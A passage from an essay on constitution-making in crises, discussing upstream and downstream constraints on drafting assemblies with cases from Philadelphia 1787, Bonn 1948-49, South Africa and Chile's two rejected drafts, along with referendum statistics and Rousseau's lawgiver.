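Elster also suggests gaining time after the vote by delaying when the constitution takes effect, if the country can wait. Drafters can usually guess who will win the next election but not one several years away, so a delay weakens their motive to write rules that favor their own party. He adds that countries in crisis can rarely wait, which brings him back to the first paradox.

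Georgia is an example, although it was amending a constitution rather than writing a new one. In October 2010 its parliament voted to move power from the president to the prime minister, starting when President Mikheil Saakashvili's last permitted term ended in 2013. Critics suspected that he planned to become prime minister, but his party lost the 2012 parliamentary election and the stronger office went to his opponents. If the critics were right, the delay did not make the drafters impartial, but it did prevent them from being sure whom they were helping. A country without a working constitution can't suspend the whole text for three years, but it can delay individual parts, such as a new electoral law, and hold the first election under temporary rules.

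Preparing before the crisis avoids this problem, because people can think while there is still time. De Gaulle's plan of 1946 was ready when he needed it in 1958, and German experts wrote a draft at Herrenchiemsee before the country's assembly met in 1948. A draft can be useful even after it has failed, as happened in Kenya. A national conference there produced a draft in 2004, and voters rejected a revised version in 2005. After a disputed election in December 2007, violence killed more than a thousand people, and the parties agreed to resume the reform. A committee of experts started from the old drafts, identified the few issues still in dispute, and concentrated on those. About two-thirds of voters approved the resulting constitution in August 2010.

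In Kenya, much of the drafting took place before the crisis, which then supplied the will to finish. Drafting early comes closer than any other method to escaping both paradoxes, but people who do it have to guess which crisis will come, and they tend to guess that it will resemble the last one. Elster's example is West Germany, which in 1949 made it harder for parliament to remove a government because Nazis and Communists had combined to do so under Weimar, though conditions in 1949 did not call for it.

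The other weakness of a ready text is that it gives power to whoever wrote it. In Rubinstein's model, the first proposer gains only a few percentage points when both sides are equally patient. In a real assembly with three weeks left, the advantage can be much larger, because changing the draft takes time the other side does not have. This risk was smaller in Kenya because the drafts came out of public hearings and a large conference, and all the main parties knew them well. De Gaulle's opponents in 1958 knew his ideas too, but they had no comparable plan of their own.

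## Limits set before an assembly meets (upstream constraints)

A draft written in advance influences an assembly mainly because it saves the assembly work. The people who create the assembly can also try to control it openly by setting limits before it meets, known as upstream constraints. If these worked reliably, a country could agree on the limits in calm times and leave the rest to a later, more hurried assembly.

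The limits can come from whoever convenes the assembly or selects its members, from an occupying power, or from the parties to a peace agreement. Most concern either the assembly's procedure or the constitution's content.

| Author | Limit on procedure | Limit on content |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | France 1789: the third estate would have as many deputies as the other two together | United States 1787: revise the Articles of Confederation only |
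| Selector | France 1789: many deputies had to insist on voting by estate | Delaware 1787: every state must have an equal vote |
| Occupier | West Germany 1948: one delegate for about every 750,000 people | West Germany 1948: a federal structure |
| Peace agreement | Nepal 2006: an elected assembly would write the constitution | Burundi 2000: no ethnic group could fill more than half of the army |

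Elster admits that the line between upstream and downstream constraints is blurred, because whoever convenes an assembly usually also decides who must ratify its work. More seriously, he points out that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint". By this standard, many instructions from conveners and selectors were only requests, because assemblies could ignore them.

### The broken mandates of 1787 and 1789

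In February 1787 the Continental Congress called a convention "for the sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation. Under the Articles, any change needed the agreement of Congress and every state legislature. The convention disregarded these limits. It wrote a new constitution, asked specially elected state conventions rather than the legislatures to ratify it, and provided that ratification by nine of the thirteen states would be enough.

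The third departure may have mattered most. Single states had already blocked plans to let Congress tax imports, and Rhode Island had refused to send anyone to Philadelphia. Under the old rule, Rhode Island could have defeated the constitution by itself.

Congress was still sitting when the constitution arrived that September, and some members objected that the Convention had exceeded its powers. But Congress had little money and hardly any troops, and several of its members had just come back from the Convention. It forwarded the text to the states without approving or condemning it.

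Delaware's instruction to its delegates worked better. The legislature told them to insist on an equal vote for every state, and Elster notes that the delegates had asked for this instruction themselves. When the Convention took up representation at the end of May, George Read of Delaware warned that the delegation might have to go home if the Convention changed the rule, and the Convention postponed the question. Delaware eventually got equal votes in the Senate but not in the House, and its delegates signed. The instruction helped them because it let them say they had no authority to compromise. Their threat was also believable, since Delaware could refuse to join the new union.

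The French deputies of 1789 also arrived with instructions. Many had to insist that the three estates vote separately, which would have let the nobles and clergy outvote the third estate by two to one, and many had to support an absolute royal veto over laws. The assembly disregarded both instructions. Its members voted as individuals, and in September they gave the King a veto that could only delay laws.

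The King had helped weaken the first of these mandates. On 23 June, when he still hoped to control the assembly, he voided any instructions that prevented deputies from choosing between separate and common debate. After he told the nobles and clergy to join the third estate, some nobles protested that their voters had forbidden them to vote as individuals. On 8 July the assembly replied that neither protests nor absences could stop its work. Each group of voters had instructed only its own few deputies, and a majority of the assembly could go ahead without them.

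Elster expects such disobedience. A country calls a constituent assembly because its existing regime is flawed, so the members have little reason to respect that regime's orders. In his later work, Elster adds that constituent assemblies believe themselves omnipotent once they exist.

This explains why an assembly would want to break its instructions, but not why it can. It also applies better to some of the bodies that issue instructions than to others. The framers in Philadelphia thought Congress had failed, but they had no power to abolish a state such as Delaware. Whether an assembly is ever justified in breaking its instructions is a separate question.

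### Bonn, 1948–49

West Germany's assembly is a harder test, because the authorities instructing it had armies in the country. The United States, Britain and France each governed a zone. In July 1948 their military governors gave the ministers-president, who headed the German state governments, three papers known as the Frankfurt Documents. In the first, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948), the governors told them to convene an assembly by 1 September. The constitution had to be democratic and federal, protect the states, give the central government adequate authority and guarantee individual rights. The governors would check the text, and then voters in each state would vote on it in a referendum.

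The ministers-president did not want to make the division of Germany permanent. They asked for a provisional "basic law" instead of a constitution, and wanted the state legislatures to ratify it instead of holding a referendum. According to Elster, the Germans argued that a referendum campaign would give Communists a dangerous opportunity to spread propaganda. The Allies eventually accepted both changes.

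In August the ministers-president sent a group of experts to the Bavarian island of Herrenchiemsee. In two weeks they wrote a draft of 149 articles, which opened with basic rights and gave the president little power. Where the experts disagreed, for instance over whether the second chamber should represent the state governments or consist of elected senators, they included both versions. The draft was not binding, but the assembly in Bonn, called the Parliamentary Council, used much of it. The Council gave much less weight to the Allies' views on taxation.

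*Cornerstone of Democracy* (Hahn, Richter and colleagues, 1995) traces that dispute through the archives of all three occupying powers. Besides the Frankfurt Documents, the governors had a confidential "Letter of Advice", under which the central government should raise only the money it needed for its own tasks. The Allies kept the letter from the Council to avoid appearing to dictate. The Council therefore planned a single federal tax administration and federal payments to poorer states, without knowing that the governors had instructions to oppose both. Drafters cannot follow a limit they don't know about, and by the time the Allies revealed this one, the German parties had begun to build compromises that depended on breaking it.

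In October, Allied officials tried to meet Konrad Adenauer, the Council's president and a Christian Democrat, to explain their position. He said a slight car accident prevented him from meeting them, although he was well enough to travel to Switzerland soon afterwards. They spoke instead to his deputy, Adolf Schönfelder, who told them that Germany could not afford two sets of tax offices. One official replied that a dictatorship would no doubt be most efficient. On 22 November the Allies gave Adenauer the main points of the letter in writing. Carlo Schmid, a leading Social Democrat, advised his colleagues to ignore them, finish the text and challenge the Allies to either accept it or dictate changes. The Council resolved to continue under its mandate from the German people, according to a telegram in U.S. State Department records (1948). Some members worried that open Allied pressure would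 discredit federalism by making it look like a foreign demand.

Schmid had judged the Allies well. In February 1949 the three governors discussed whether to reject the draft, as the American diplomat Robert Murphy (1949) reported in *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Assistant Secretary*. General Lucius Clay, the American governor, thought they could "probably only get what we want by dictating it", and he was prepared to have no West German government at all. The British governor, Sir Brian Robertson, answered that a rejection would lead either to dictation or to the interruption of their whole programme for western Germany. He did not think the draft's faults were serious enough to justify either.

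In March the military governors told the Germans that they were "prepared to disregard some of these deviations" but not others (*Text of Statement Made on Behalf of the Military Governors*). This invited the Germans to find out which deviations the governors would disregard. Negotiations over taxes broke down within weeks.

The Council's composition strengthened its position. The Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats each had 27 of the 65 votes, so they had to compromise with each other. Birke (1995), in *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution*, shows that Robertson came to value this compromise more than the Allied rules on finance. He would have approved a compromise text even though it broke those rules, read strictly. He intended to refuse a text that met the Allied demands if the Christian Democrats passed it without Social Democratic votes, because he expected state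 legislatures with Social Democratic majorities to reject it.

On 8 April the three foreign ministers, meeting in Washington, agreed to give way. They let the governors decide when to tell the Council, and Clay delayed. On 20 April the Social Democrats met in Hanover and publicly defied the Allies, who announced their concession two days later. The party credited its own courage for the concession, but Robertson had told its leaders about it a week earlier, as Birke confirms.

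Under the final compromise of 25 April, the central government could transfer money to poorer states if the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, approved. The Allies also got part of what they wanted, because the Basic Law divided tax collection between federal and state offices.

The Allied military governors also kept some limits in full. In the *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (German History in Documents and Images, 1949), they approved the Basic Law with reservations. Berlin could send only nonvoting representatives to the new parliament, certain federal police powers needed Allied permission, and the boundaries of most states could not change. Everything was subject to an Occupation Statute that reserved wide powers to the Allies.

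Elster concludes that the Germans by and large won. Friedrich (1949), in *Rebuilding the German Constitution, II*, wrote that the charter was "not the creation of a free people". Both judgements can be true, because the Germans won most of the arguments about how their state would work internally, while the Allies kept control of its foreign relations and could still intervene in its domestic affairs. The Allies' broad requirements, such as federalism and individual rights, are weak evidence that upstream constraints work, because most of the Council's members wanted them anyway.

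### The Prague coup

Elster thinks the most important reason for the Germans' success was the Communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. After that, the Germans could argue that an excessively decentralised Germany would be easy prey for the Communists.

The coup came six months before the Council met, so it first affected the Allies, who were then holding a conference in London. France wanted a loose confederation of German states. When the Benelux countries proposed something similar, the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, asked how secure several small German states would be against a threat from the East, according to Hahn and colleagues. On 20 March the Soviet Union walked out of the four-power council that governed Germany. France faced isolation and accepted the American timetable for a West German state.

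By the time the Germans began to resist, the Allies already needed the state that the Germans were designing, and that need grew over the winter. Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin, and the Allies feared that Moscow would offer new talks on a united Germany before the western state existed. The memory of the Treaty of Versailles also made them reluctant to impose terms that later German governments could blame on foreigners. The coup was therefore the first of several developments that gave the Allies more to lose by using their veto. It probably explains the defeat of the French plan better than it explains the concession on taxes fourteen months later.

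### South Africa, 1993–96

In South Africa the parties themselves agreed on the limits. The African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win the country's first election open to all races, wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution, and argued that unelected negotiators had no right to settle a permanent one. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, feared that an ANC majority would write whatever it liked, so it wanted guarantees before it gave up power.

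South Africa's negotiators divided the writing of a new constitution into two stages. In 1993 they wrote an interim constitution with 33 principles that the final one would have to follow. Shortly before the election of April 1994, they added a thirty-fourth, on self-determination for communities with a shared culture and language, to persuade right-wing Afrikaners to take part. The two chambers of the new parliament would sit together as the Constitutional Assembly, with two years to adopt the final text by a two-thirds majority. Ginsburg and Bisarya, in *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, trace the voting rule back to an early agreement to proceed by "sufficient consensus", which in practice gave a veto only to the two main parties.

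Some of the principles were very general, such as the one requiring a democratic system of government. Others were specific enough for a court to apply. One required special procedures and majorities for constitutional amendments, and another barred the final text from giving the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the final text complied with all 34 principles. Parliament could amend most of the interim constitution, but not the principles or the certification requirement.

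The ANC won 312 of the Assembly's 490 seats, 15 short of two-thirds. On 8 May 1996, one day before the deadline, the Assembly adopted a constitution by 421 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. The Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party that wanted stronger provinces, had withdrawn from the Assembly the year before.

The Court refused to certify the text on 6 September. It said that most of the constitution complied and that the Assembly should be able to correct the rest without much difficulty. Among the faults it found:

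- The Bill of Rights was too easy to amend.
- The provinces had substantially less power than before.
- Individual employers had no right to bargain collectively with workers.
- The text protected certain statutes, including the main labour law, from constitutional review.
- The auditor-general and the public protector, who investigates misconduct by officials, were too easy to dismiss.

The Assembly passed a revised text on 11 October. Amending the Bill of Rights now required the support of six of the nine provinces as well as two-thirds of the National Assembly. The Court certified this version on 4 December. It found that the provinces still had less power than under the interim constitution, but no longer substantially less. President Nelson Mandela signed the constitution on 10 December.

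The assembly complied with the ruling by eleven judges even though an overwhelming majority of its members had approved the first text. The ANC gave up little by complying, because the Court had asked for only a few changes and the ANC agreed with most of the principles. Defying the Court would have broken the bargain that had brought a peaceful transfer of power, while the civil service and many army officers from the old regime were still in place. Nobody knows what the ANC would have done if the Court had struck down something it cared about deeply, so the case shows only that a court can enforce moderate limits on a willing assembly. Other countries have copied the method, including Chile, whose parties agreed on twelve principles in 2022 before voters elected a new drafting body.

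### Choosing the members

Unlike an instruction, a selection rule has already taken effect when the assembly meets. The Parliamentary Council could argue with the Allies about taxes, but state legislatures had already chosen its members in proportion to population, and it could not easily change that. In France, the King could not take back his decision to double the number of third-estate deputies, and the doubling gave that estate the advantage once deputies voted individually. Conveners who distrust an assembly may therefore achieve more by deciding who sits in it than by telling it what to do.

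Cross-voting was one rule that aimed at moderation. In a handful of French districts in 1789, notably the Dauphiné, the three estates jointly chose the deputies for each estate. The hope was that a noble who needed commoners' votes would have to appeal to the general interest. Elster calls the method fragile because voters can also use it to elect a rival group's most insignificant candidates.

Václav Havel and his advisers had a similar purpose when they chose proportional voting for Czechoslovakia in 1990. The Communists won about 14 percent of the vote and 47 of the 300 seats. Elster thinks Havel's impartiality did a lot of harm, because the Communist deputies, especially those from Slovakia, became "constitution wreckers". The assembly never agreed on a new federal constitution, and the country split at the end of 1992.

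An older rule was probably at least as harmful. The federal arrangements of 1968 required a constitutional law to win three-fifths of the lower house and three-fifths of both the Czech and the Slovak halves of the upper house. Each half had 75 members, so 31 Slovaks could block any constitutional text. Havel's Slovak allies won fewer than half of the Slovak seats and then split in 1991. Under majority voting they might have won many more seats, but they could still have split over how much independence Slovakia should have. Havel could choose the electoral system, but he had inherited the three-fifths rule. The two worked badly together because proportional elections bring more groups into an assembly, and a high voting threshold then gives more of them a veto.

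Venezuela took the opposite approach in 1999. President Hugo Chávez's government designed an electoral system under which his supporters won more than 90 percent of the seats in a constituent assembly with roughly half to two-thirds of the vote, depending on the estimate. The assembly finished its constitution in a little over three months, and Chávez's opponents had almost no say in it.

### Why some limits hold

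One explanation is that a limit holds if someone who can enforce it will still be there when the assembly finishes. This fits South Africa, where the Court remained in place after the Assembly finished, and Bangladesh, where the interim government told the next parliament to act as a reform council and then left office, and the new majority refused.

In two of the main cases, limits failed even though the body that set them was still in place. The Continental Congress outlasted the Federal Convention by more than a year but enforced nothing. The Allies remained in Germany with troops and a veto, and still lost most of the argument over taxes. An enforcer also has to prefer using its power to accepting the breach, which depends heavily on whether it can reject part of the text without losing the rest.

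Suppose the enforcer rates losing the whole constitution as a harm of 10 and each breach of its instructions as a harm of 3. If the enforcer can only accept or reject the whole text, the assembly can safely commit three breaches, because their total harm is 9. If the enforcer can strike out individual clauses, at a harm of 1 each, it will strike out every clause that breaches its instructions.

The governors' discussion in February 1949 followed this reasoning closely. When the French governor, General Pierre Koenig, suggested suspending certain articles, Clay objected that they could not suspend the one on finance, because the government would fall apart without it. Robertson thought they could approve the clause on Berlin but suspend it for a time. In the end, Berlin's representatives had no vote, and the Allies compromised on finance. South Africa's Court could also reject particular clauses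 without much disruption, because the interim constitution stayed in force while the Assembly corrected them.

The body that enforces the limits must also be one that the assembly cannot dismiss or replace. In April 1999 Venezuela's Supreme Court ruled that the constituent assembly would have to respect the existing constitution. In August the assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary and claimed the power to dismiss judges. A majority of the Court gave in, the Court's president resigned, and by the end of the year the assembly had replaced it.

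France in 1958 is a different kind of exception. De Gaulle's government broadly kept to the five conditions parliament had set, although parliament had adjourned and could hardly have enforced them. De Gaulle could accept the conditions because they left room for the constitution he already wanted.

This explanation comes from a handful of cases, so we should expect it to fit them. Kosovo gives it a partial test. International mediation led by Martti Ahtisaari produced detailed protections for Serbs and other minorities before the country declared independence in 2008. Ginsburg and Bisarya report that approval by Kosovo's elected assembly mattered little compared with the foreign approval the drafters needed. The foreign supervisors could insist on the protections because Kosovo's leaders depended on Western states for recognition and security.

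International supervision of Kosovo ended in 2012, but amending the constitution still requires the consent of two-thirds of the deputies in seats reserved for minorities. These deputies can therefore block amendments that would remove the limits protecting their communities, even without outside help.

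## Limits set by ratification (downstream constraints)

Downstream constraints, the limits that come from ratification, work mainly because drafters guess what the ratifier would refuse and leave it out before any vote. Kosovo's drafters, for example, wrote knowing that they needed foreign approval. When a ratifier approves every text, we therefore can't tell from the voting record how much the ratifier influenced what was written.

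Drafters will adjust a text to suit the ratifier only if they know roughly what the ratifier wants, care about avoiding rejection, and believe that the ratifier could refuse and that a refusal would take effect. A party that likes the existing constitution may not mind rejection, so it can gamble on an extreme text.

### Ratifiers in 1787 and 1789

Elster argues that the framers of the American constitution could not ignore the states' interests because the states had to ratify it. On 21 August 1787 Charles Pinckney told the Federal Convention that South Carolina would never accept a plan that prohibited the slave trade. The Convention later barred Congress from banning the trade before 1808. Most delegates could not check Pinckney's claim, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The need for ratification can therefore give bargaining power to a delegate who says he knows what his state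 will refuse.

The Convention misjudged the demand for a bill of rights. Five days before the signing, the state delegations unanimously voted down a proposal to prepare one, and the lack of one became one of the main complaints of the constitution's opponents. Massachusetts ratified by only 187 votes to 168, after supporters agreed to recommend amendments, and several other states then recommended amendments too. Congress proposed the Bill of Rights in 1789. The constitution was ratified despite the framers' mistake because enough of the ratifiers were willing to approve it first and trust Congress to correct it later.

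In France, the King claimed a veto over the constitution itself. Elster thinks the King was certain to use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over ordinary laws. The deputies gave him only the power to delay laws, which suggests that they took his threat only somewhat seriously. On 5 October 1789, with a crowd from Paris at Versailles, he unconditionally accepted the constitutional articles the deputies had passed so far. After that, they had little reason to fear his refusal.

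The authority that creates an assembly usually also chooses who ratifies its text, and may decide what happens if the text is rejected. In 1978, as Ginsburg and colleagues note, Ecuador's military government asked voters to choose between a new text and the constitution of 1945, so even a vote against the new text was a vote for a constitution. But an assembly that can defy the authority that convened it may also be able to change who ratifies its text, as the framers in Philadelphia did when they bypassed the state legislatures.

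### Chile's first attempt, 2019–2022

Chile is the best recent test of anticipation, because its voters rejected two very different drafts within sixteen months.

In October 2019 a small rise in metro fares in Santiago, Chile, set off protests. Rioters burned metro stations, and President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency and sent soldiers into the streets. On 25 October more than a million people marched in the city. About thirty people died in the unrest. The protesters complained about pensions, health care and the cost of living, and many blamed the 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had written and later governments had heavily amended.

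Early on 15 November, party leaders from the right and much of the left signed an agreement to hold a referendum on whether to replace it. The Communist Party stayed out. Gabriel Boric, then a left-wing member of parliament, signed in his own name without his party's support. The agreement set these terms for the drafting:

- The drafters would have to approve every provision by a two-thirds majority.
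- They would start from a blank page, so no article of the old constitution would survive just because they could not agree on a new one.
- Voters would decide on the finished text in a second referendum, with compulsory voting.
- If they rejected it, the constitution of 1980 would stay in force.

The right accepted the blank page because it expected to win at least a third of the seats, which would let it block anything it strongly opposed.

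The pandemic delayed the first referendum until October 2020. About 78 percent of voters voted for a new constitution, and a similar share chose an entirely elected convention to write it. Only about half the electorate voted. In May 2021, with even lower turnout, Chileans elected 155 members, 17 of them to seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. The main right-wing list won 37 seats, 15 fewer than it needed to block a provision. Independents, many of them active in the protests, also won many seats. The right had therefore lost its veto before the convention met, which left the final referendum as its only check.

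The convention worked for a year and produced a draft of 388 articles. It would have made Chile a plurinational state, meaning one made up of several nations, and recognised separate Indigenous justice systems. It would also have replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber and guaranteed access to abortion, and it included a long list of social and environmental rights. On 4 September 2022 about 62 percent of voters rejected the draft, and it lost in every region.

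Just after the vote, the polling firm Cadem asked people who had voted against the draft why, and allowed more than one answer. About 40 percent mentioned the convention's poor conduct and distrust of its members. About 35 percent mentioned plurinationality and Indigenous autonomy, and almost 30 percent disapproved of Boric, who had become president that March and supported the draft. The convention had given people reasons for distrust. For example, one of its vice-presidents, who had campaigned as a cancer patient, admitted in September 2021 that he did not have cancer. But reasons given after a vote may partly repeat what people heard during the campaign.

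Compulsory voting changed the electorate, but that alone can't explain the result. About 5.5 million more people voted in 2022 than in 2020. If all of them had rejected the draft, along with the 1.6 million people who opposed a new constitution in 2020, there would have been 7.1 million votes against it, but there were 7.9 million. So if everyone who voted in 2020 voted again, at least about 800,000 people who had not opposed a new constitution rejected this one.

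### Chile's second attempt, 2022–2023

In December 2022 most of the parties in Congress agreed to try again under much tighter limits. They set twelve principles, several of which reversed unpopular parts of the first draft. For example, Chile would remain a unitary state with a two-chamber Congress, and its Indigenous peoples would be part of a single, indivisible nation. Congress appointed 24 experts to write a first version, which an elected council could amend. A committee of 14 jurists would check compliance with the principles, a job that South Africa had given to a court.

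| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 155 elected members | 24 appointed experts, then 51 elected members |
| Majority needed to pass a provision | Two-thirds | Three-fifths in the elected council |
| Limits on content | A few, such as respect for democracy and existing treaties | Twelve principles |
| Strongest group | The left and independents | The right |
| Vote for the draft | 38 percent | 44 percent |
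| Vote against the draft | 62 percent | 56 percent |

The experts, nominated by parties of the left and the right, agreed on a draft by June 2023. But in the council election that May, the Republican Party, which had opposed replacing the old constitution, won 23 seats, and a more traditional right-wing list won 11. Together they had more than three-fifths of the council, and the left had too few seats to block anything. About a fifth of voters cast blank or spoiled ballots.

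The council moved the experts' text to the right. Its version exempted people's main homes from property tax and required the rapid expulsion of many migrants who had entered illegally. It also changed the clause on the life of the unborn, and critics feared the new wording would endanger a 2017 law allowing abortion in three circumstances. The council adopted the text by 33 votes to 17, and voters rejected it on 17 December 2023, after polls had shown the opponents ahead for months. Estimates based on polling-station results suggest that young women voted against it by an especially wide margin. This is consistent with abortion having influenced their votes, but it does not prove that abortion decided the outcome.

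Boric said on the night of the vote that his government would not start a third attempt. In January 2025 Congress passed a pension reform, one of the protesters' main demands, as an ordinary law. José Antonio Kast, the Republican leader, won the presidential election that December and took office in March 2026 with the 1980 constitution still in force.

### Why the drafters misjudged the voters

*Cases of Failed Amendments*, a chapter that compares Chile with Italy, argues that both countries held referendums because approval was expected to be easy. Italy's prime minister, Matteo Renzi, sought to reduce the Senate's powers, lost the December 2016 referendum by about 59 percent to 41, and resigned. In Chile, however, the parties agreed to the final referendum before anyone knew who would write the text. Overconfidence could still have affected the drafters, but it does not explain why their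 text had to be put to a referendum.

Drafters can foresee a defeat and still be unable to agree on how to avoid it. Members of the first convention had some reason for confidence, since more than three-quarters of those voting had asked for a new constitution and voters had then elected them to write it. But polls showed opponents ahead from about April 2022, while the convention was still voting on articles. The convention did make some concessions to public opinion, voting down several radical proposals, including one to nationalise the large mines. To go further, members would have had to agree on which articles to give up, and a group that lost something it cared about could withdraw its support from the rest.

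In August 2022 the parties in Boric's government promised to amend the most unpopular parts of the draft if voters approved it. The same method had worked in Massachusetts in 1788. But many Americans at that time thought the Articles of Confederation were failing, while Chileans had a working constitution that was becoming easier to change. Amending it had required three-fifths of each chamber of Congress, or two-thirds for the most important chapters. Less than two weeks before the referendum, Congress reduced this to four-sevenths for every chapter. Politicians on the right and in the centre promised further reform if voters rejected the draft, so people could vote against it and still hope for change.

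The members of the second council had seen all this, and they had a draft that experts from both sides could accept. The Republicans probably wanted to win, since they campaigned for their text and its defeat embarrassed them. But they had less to fear from losing, because the existing constitution would then remain, and a party that can live with defeat has less reason to give up clauses its supporters like. The twelve principles did little to help, because they guarded mainly against the mistakes of the first draft.

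In both attempts, one side won so many seats that it could meet the supermajority rule without the other's votes, so the rule did not force a compromise. The excluded side then campaigned against the text. If the parties had guaranteed each main bloc a veto, whatever the election result, the drafters would have had to negotiate with people who knew the other half of the electorate. But they might also have failed to produce a text, as Nepal's first assembly did.

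### Had the crisis passed?

Chileans voted on the first draft nearly three years after the protests. In surveys by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research institute, people named pensions, health and education as their main concerns in December 2019, but by the end of 2022 crime came first. Inflation had also reached about 14 percent in August 2022. Fewer Chileans now expected a new constitution to solve their problems.

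Michel (2017), in *The Process of Constitution-Making*, offers a model of why this might matter. He reduces a constitution to one question, how tightly it limits the government. Drafters expect to govern, so tight limits cost them money and power in the short run, although they also gain later from a richer economy. Voters prefer tight limits. If they reject a draft, they have to wait for another one. If d, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that the next draft keeps for them after the wait, they accept when:

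value of this draft ≥ d × expected value of the next draft

Suppose voters value the next draft at 10. In calm times d might be 0.9, so they will reject anything worth less than 9. In a crisis they badly need a settlement, so d might fall to 0.5, and they will accept anything worth at least 5. A constitution that ends the disorder but places no limits on the government might be worth 6 to them, so they would reject it in calm times and accept it in a crisis. Michel concludes that a referendum restrains drafters least when voters most need protection.

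Chile fits the voters' side of the model fairly well. By 2022 the crisis had passed and voters could wait, so they were harder to please. But that cannot fully explain the results, because the second draft came fifteen months later and got six points more support. The contents of the drafts and the politicians behind them must have mattered too.

Michel's model describes Chile's drafters poorly. He assumes that drafters predict the vote perfectly and gain nothing from a rejection, so in his model voters never reject a draft. He acknowledges that real drafters can be wrong, citing the failed referendums on the European Union's constitution. Both assumptions failed in Chile. The first convention misjudged the voters, and a rejection of the second council's draft would leave in place a constitution that the council's Republicans had wanted to keep.

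### What the statistics show

Michel tested the voters' side with data on referendums on new constitutions between 1945 and 2012, in which the average yes vote was 83 percent. He compared the yes vote with an index of domestic conflict based on *New York Times* reports of riots, strikes, assassinations and similar events, and controlled for income, education, ethnic divisions and democracy. He had complete data for 49 to 88 referendums, depending on the version of the test.

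In all five main versions, the yes vote was higher where there was more conflict, as the model predicts, but the relationship was weak. In the version with the largest effect, a rise in conflict of one standard deviation went with about two extra percentage points of yes votes. Only that version met even the lenient 10 percent standard of statistical significance. Rigged votes could also distort the results, and Michel could not leave out the dictatorships because only 18 votes would have remained.

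He finds more support in the four failed referendums in his analysis: Uruguay in 1980, Albania in 1994, Zimbabwe in 2000 and Kenya in 2005. All four took place in what he considers normal times, and the drafts gave the executive a great deal of power. This is suggestive, but many successful referendums may also have taken place in normal times, and he does not compare the failure rates. Uruguay was a military dictatorship in 1980, and a count of riots and strikes can make a country look calm when its people are afraid to protest.

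France is a counterexample that Michel does not discuss. In May 1946, while the country was still recovering from the war and had only provisional institutions, about 53 percent of French voters rejected a draft constitution. A new assembly revised the text, giving it a stronger second chamber, and voters approved it that October. So voters can reject a draft even in hard times, and their rejection can lead drafters to change it.

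*The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, by Elkins and Hudson, uses a longer record, Hudson's (2019) *An Historical Dataset of the Constitutional Referendum*, which covers nearly every national constitutional referendum from 1789 to 2016. It finds that referendums on new constitutions almost never fail, whereas almost 40 percent of those on amendments do. New constitutions could pass so often because drafters correctly anticipate what voters will accept, but also because of fraud, a habit of voting yes, or selection, since leaders who can choose whether to hold a referendum tend to hold one only when they expect to win.

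The constitution that stays in force after a "no" vote may explain part of the gap between new constitutions and amendments. A country that rejects an amendment usually keeps a constitution that works, while one that rejects a whole new constitution may be left with an old one that few people will defend. Chile's two votes resembled votes on amendments in this respect. Australia shows how hard it can be for governments to amend a constitution that voters can live with. Its voters have approved only 8 of the 45 changes that federal governments have proposed, according to Kildea (2025). They have approved 9 of the 12 that state governments put to them, so they do not habitually reject constitutional change. Federal proposals also face a harder test, because they need a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states.

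One way to find out whether referendums restrain drafters is to compare constitutions that went through a referendum with those that did not, as Ginsburg and colleagues did. Constitutions put to a referendum were more likely to contain nearly every category of right, and more likely to provide for universal suffrage, a secret ballot and a public vote on amendments. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether voters could elect or remove various officials. Ginsburg and colleagues warn against concluding that the referendums caused any of this, because leaders who have already decided to democratise may choose both a referendum and a generous list of rights. Written rights may also do little to limit a government in practice. Michel (2016), in *Ulysses’ bonds*, an earlier version of his study, cites the political scientist John Carey's finding that a referendum alone did not increase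 the constraints on future governments.

Many of these votes gave drafters little to fear. Ginsburg and colleagues examined how 460 constitutions were made. Of these, 108 went to a referendum, and in 57 of those cases the executive was the only other body with a formal part in the process. They knew the regime type for 291 of the constitutions. Military regimes had adopted 92 of these and held referendums on 47 of the 92. In February 1938 the Romanian government published a new constitution and put it to a vote three days later, under a state of siege, with voters announcing their choice aloud.

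## What gives founders authority in an emergency

A vote under a state of siege does little to justify a constitution. Even a free vote depends on earlier decisions about who may take part, what the question is and how large a majority is enough, and somebody has to make those decisions before any constitution has authorised them to. As an argument, the difficulty runs:

1. People who make basic law for others need the authority to do so.
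2. Authority comes from rules about who may decide, and how.
3. Founders are writing those rules, because the old ones have collapsed or are what they want to replace.
4. So founders lack authority at the moment they need it.

In calm times a country can use its amendment procedure, as Sweden did in 1974. In a crisis the procedure may no longer exist, or the public may want to remove the politicians who control it.

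### Rousseau's lawgiver

In *The Social Contract* (1762), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a related circular problem in people's judgement. People need public spirit to prefer good institutions to ones that merely suit them, but they acquire public spirit by living under good institutions. For a new people to choose well, he wrote, "the effect would have to become the cause".

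Rousseau's solution was a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who drafts the laws but holds no office and can't enact anything. Lycurgus gave up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws, and many Greek towns asked foreigners to write theirs. The people have to approve the laws in a free vote. Since the lawgiver can't command them, and argument won't persuade people who lack public spirit, he tells them that the laws come from the gods.

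Rousseau's separation of drafting from ruling is practical, and the French deputies did something similar in 1791 by barring themselves from the next legislature. The appeal to the gods is harder to defend. Rousseau admits that anyone can bribe an oracle, and holds that only a wise lawgiver's work will last. Voters can't use that test because they have to decide before they know what will last, and in a crisis they may be especially ready to believe an impostor.

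### The will of the nation

Sieyès rejected the second step of the argument. In his January 1789 pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?*, he held that a nation exists before its laws and doesn't need legal permission to change them. Partlett explains in *The Dangers of Popular Constitution-Making* that Sieyès thought a nation normally acts through representatives under fixed rules and uses its constituent power only in exceptional situations.

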